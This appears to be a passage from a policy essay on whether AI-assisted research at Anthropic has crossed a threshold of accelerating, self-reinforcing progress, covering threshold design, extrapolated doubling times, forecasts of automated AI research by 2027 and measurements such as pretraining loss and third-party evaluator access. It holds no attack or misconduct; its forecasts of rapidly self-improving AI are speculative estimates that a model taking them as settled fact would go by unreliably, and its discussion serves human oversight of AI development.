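Even this plan depends on an early trigger. In August, Anthropic intended to complete the safeguards by the time its models reached the threshold, but Mowshowitz judged that they were not close to complete. Less than four months after the last date covered by the August report, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

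### Drawing a line through a gradual change

The strong evidence for a gradual change also counts against any single threshold. A laboratory does not change in any particular way when its pace rises from 1.97 to 2.03 times the old one. A yes-or-no threshold also hides how close a figure is to the line. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that it would have been more informative to describe the August figure as roughly two than as less than two.

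A threshold can be useful without marking a sudden change. The risk from high blood pressure rises smoothly, but doctors still use a cut-off because they have to decide when to prescribe a drug. The cut-off depends on how harmful both the condition and the treatment are. Similarly, a laboratory should choose its threshold based on how long its safeguards take to build and how much it would lose by building them too soon.

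Suppose the safeguards take nine months to prepare, and the pace of research, as a multiple of the old pace, rises by 0.05 a month. To have them ready when the pace reaches 2, the laboratory must start at 1.55. If its estimate could be 0.3 too low, it should start when the estimate reaches 1.25. It will then sometimes start before research has sped up at all, which does little harm if the first step is to hire security engineers, but a lot if it is to halt a training run.

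This is a reason to set several thresholds with different consequences. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards. A company could also act before it is certain, for example by starting work once it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it has crossed a threshold. Under such a rule, METR and Anthropic would have needed to agree only that the July models were reasonably likely to have crossed it.

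The acceleration may also be temporary, like the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. A laboratory that responded to every spurt with expensive safeguards would waste some of them. But it can't easily tell a spurt from a lasting acceleration while it is happening, and even a spurt could raise capabilities past a point where better safeguards are necessary. The possibility that an acceleration is temporary is therefore a better reason to review safeguards later than to delay them.

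Feedback that runs through several companies is harder to deal with. In Burtsev's model, every laboratory can be below 1 while the group is above it, so each could truthfully report that it had not crossed the threshold. Companies can set thresholds together, but only if they measure the same things. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. It thinks the best solution would be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough.

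A threshold may be visible only in hindsight, as Anthropic admitted to investors. Early-warning lines help only if they use evidence that appears before the benchmark scores do. Trends in agents' success on delegated research, or in how much of the work people still do, can change months before a better model comes out. But these trends are less closely connected to the pace of progress, so a laboratory has to choose between a timely warning and a reliable one, or use both and accept that they will sometimes conflict.

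### Extrapolating from a doubled pace

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already. She reasoned that if AI now lets researchers do in about a month what used to take them a year, and each better model speeds them up further, the next improvements will arrive sooner and bring still larger gains. This extrapolation, which she calls naive, implies superintelligence within a year.

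The extrapolation holds only if METR's estimate is roughly right and AI is the main reason for the faster pace. AI's help must also keep growing as models improve, with no new bottleneck in experiments, data or evaluation. Most importantly, each further increase in speed must not require much more progress than the last one did.

To see how much depends on that last assumption, suppose a laboratory is now progressing at twice its old pace, and needs two more years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, to double its speed again. These are the times for that doubling and the next two:

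| Progress needed for each further doubling | From 2 to 4 times the old pace | From 4 to 8 times | From 8 to 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same each time | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Twice as much each time | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Three times as much each time | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months |

In the top row, progress explodes within two years. In the middle row, the pace doubles every year, and in the bottom row, each doubling takes longer than the last. All three laboratories look identical for the first year. Data from 2026 contains at most one doubling of the pace, so it can show that Anthropic has accelerated but not which row the company is in.

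Other forecasts use similar reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away, and that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 in which AI takes over AI research. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data on the share of its research done by AI. Todd expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and thinks it plausible that the research will be nearly fully automated by the end of that year.

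These dates are for different events. Claude could lead research while people still did a good deal of it, and full automation would not by itself bring superintelligence. The forecasts also rest largely on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than if each used different evidence. For Todd's date to be right, AI would have to go from not seeming close to replacing Anthropic's research staff to nearly replacing them in about a year.

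However, Cotra, Greenblatt and METR's team all recently underestimated how fast AI would advance, which is a reason not to dismiss the early dates. These errors don't show that the next forecast will also be an underestimate.

Extrapolations like these are more useful for deciding when to prepare than for predicting a date. If Anthropic is in the top row of the table, its pace would double again in about a year, and once more six months after that. If there is even a modest chance of this, safeguards that take nine months to build would have to be under way before anyone could know which row was right.

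### Measurements that would locate the threshold

The measure companies have shared most recently is pretraining loss, the average penalty a model gets for predicting text badly, measured after the first stage of training. Researchers often express it as perplexity, which is *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of 7.4, which means the model's uncertainty about the next token is equal to that of a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.9 gives a perplexity of 6.7.

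In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss for models going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This would replace a single threshold with a series. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks basing limits on it has three drawbacks that a complete system would have to mitigate.

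Loss is an incomplete measure of the research loop. It doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, or from improvements to the harness. AIDE², for example, produced a better research agent without changing its model's loss. A laboratory can also lower its loss without any help from AI, by using more training compute.

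Other measurements would be more informative about the loop itself:

| Measurement | What it would help to establish | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Work done by research teams that get a newer or an older model at random | How much capability adds to research | Nobody, until a laboratory runs the trial |
| Compute for experiments, agents, training and customers, year by year | Whether chips or AI explain a speed-up | The laboratories |
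| The share of research that AI does, and how well people oversee it | How close the loop is to running without people | The laboratories |
| The share of agents' findings that reach the next model | Operational closure | The laboratories, in their code and training records |
| Scores of unreleased models, dated by when staff could use them | The pace of progress, with less delay | The laboratories; METR has seen Anthropic's |
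| Pretraining loss | The pace of the first stage of training | OpenAI and Anthropic have published theirs |

Cunningham and colleagues proposed the randomised trial, which would fill the largest gap in the evidence on the feedback condition. Anthropic has proposed that laboratories publish figures on compute, how much of their research AI does, and how well they oversee the AI's actions, and it has released a snapshot of its own figures. A snapshot can help place a laboratory on a scale of autonomy, but showing acceleration or feedback would take several years of figures or a detailed reconstruction of past ones.

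Laboratories can easily record the dates on which staff get access to a model. Brinsa points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation. If laboratories published these access dates along with the scores, outsiders could measure the pace noticeably sooner, without waiting for public releases, which some models never get.

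Laboratories have a reason to keep some of this secret, since competitors could copy their methods, and METR found some of the redacted material hard to describe without revealing sensitive information. But identifying a threshold doesn't require publishing the methods. An outside evaluator could publish the ratio of the current pace to the old one, with a range, and confirm how much research compute had grown without revealing how laboratories used it.

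That would require evaluators to have broad access and the right to publish such figures even when a company objected. METR lacked that right at Anthropic. Anthropic now plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

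Better data from Anthropic would still leave out OpenAI, Google and the Chinese laboratories. If gains at one laboratory contribute to research at the others, estimating the feedback for the whole group requires comparable figures from all of them. Competitors are unlikely to show each other those figures, but an evaluator with access to several laboratories could combine them and publish only the total.
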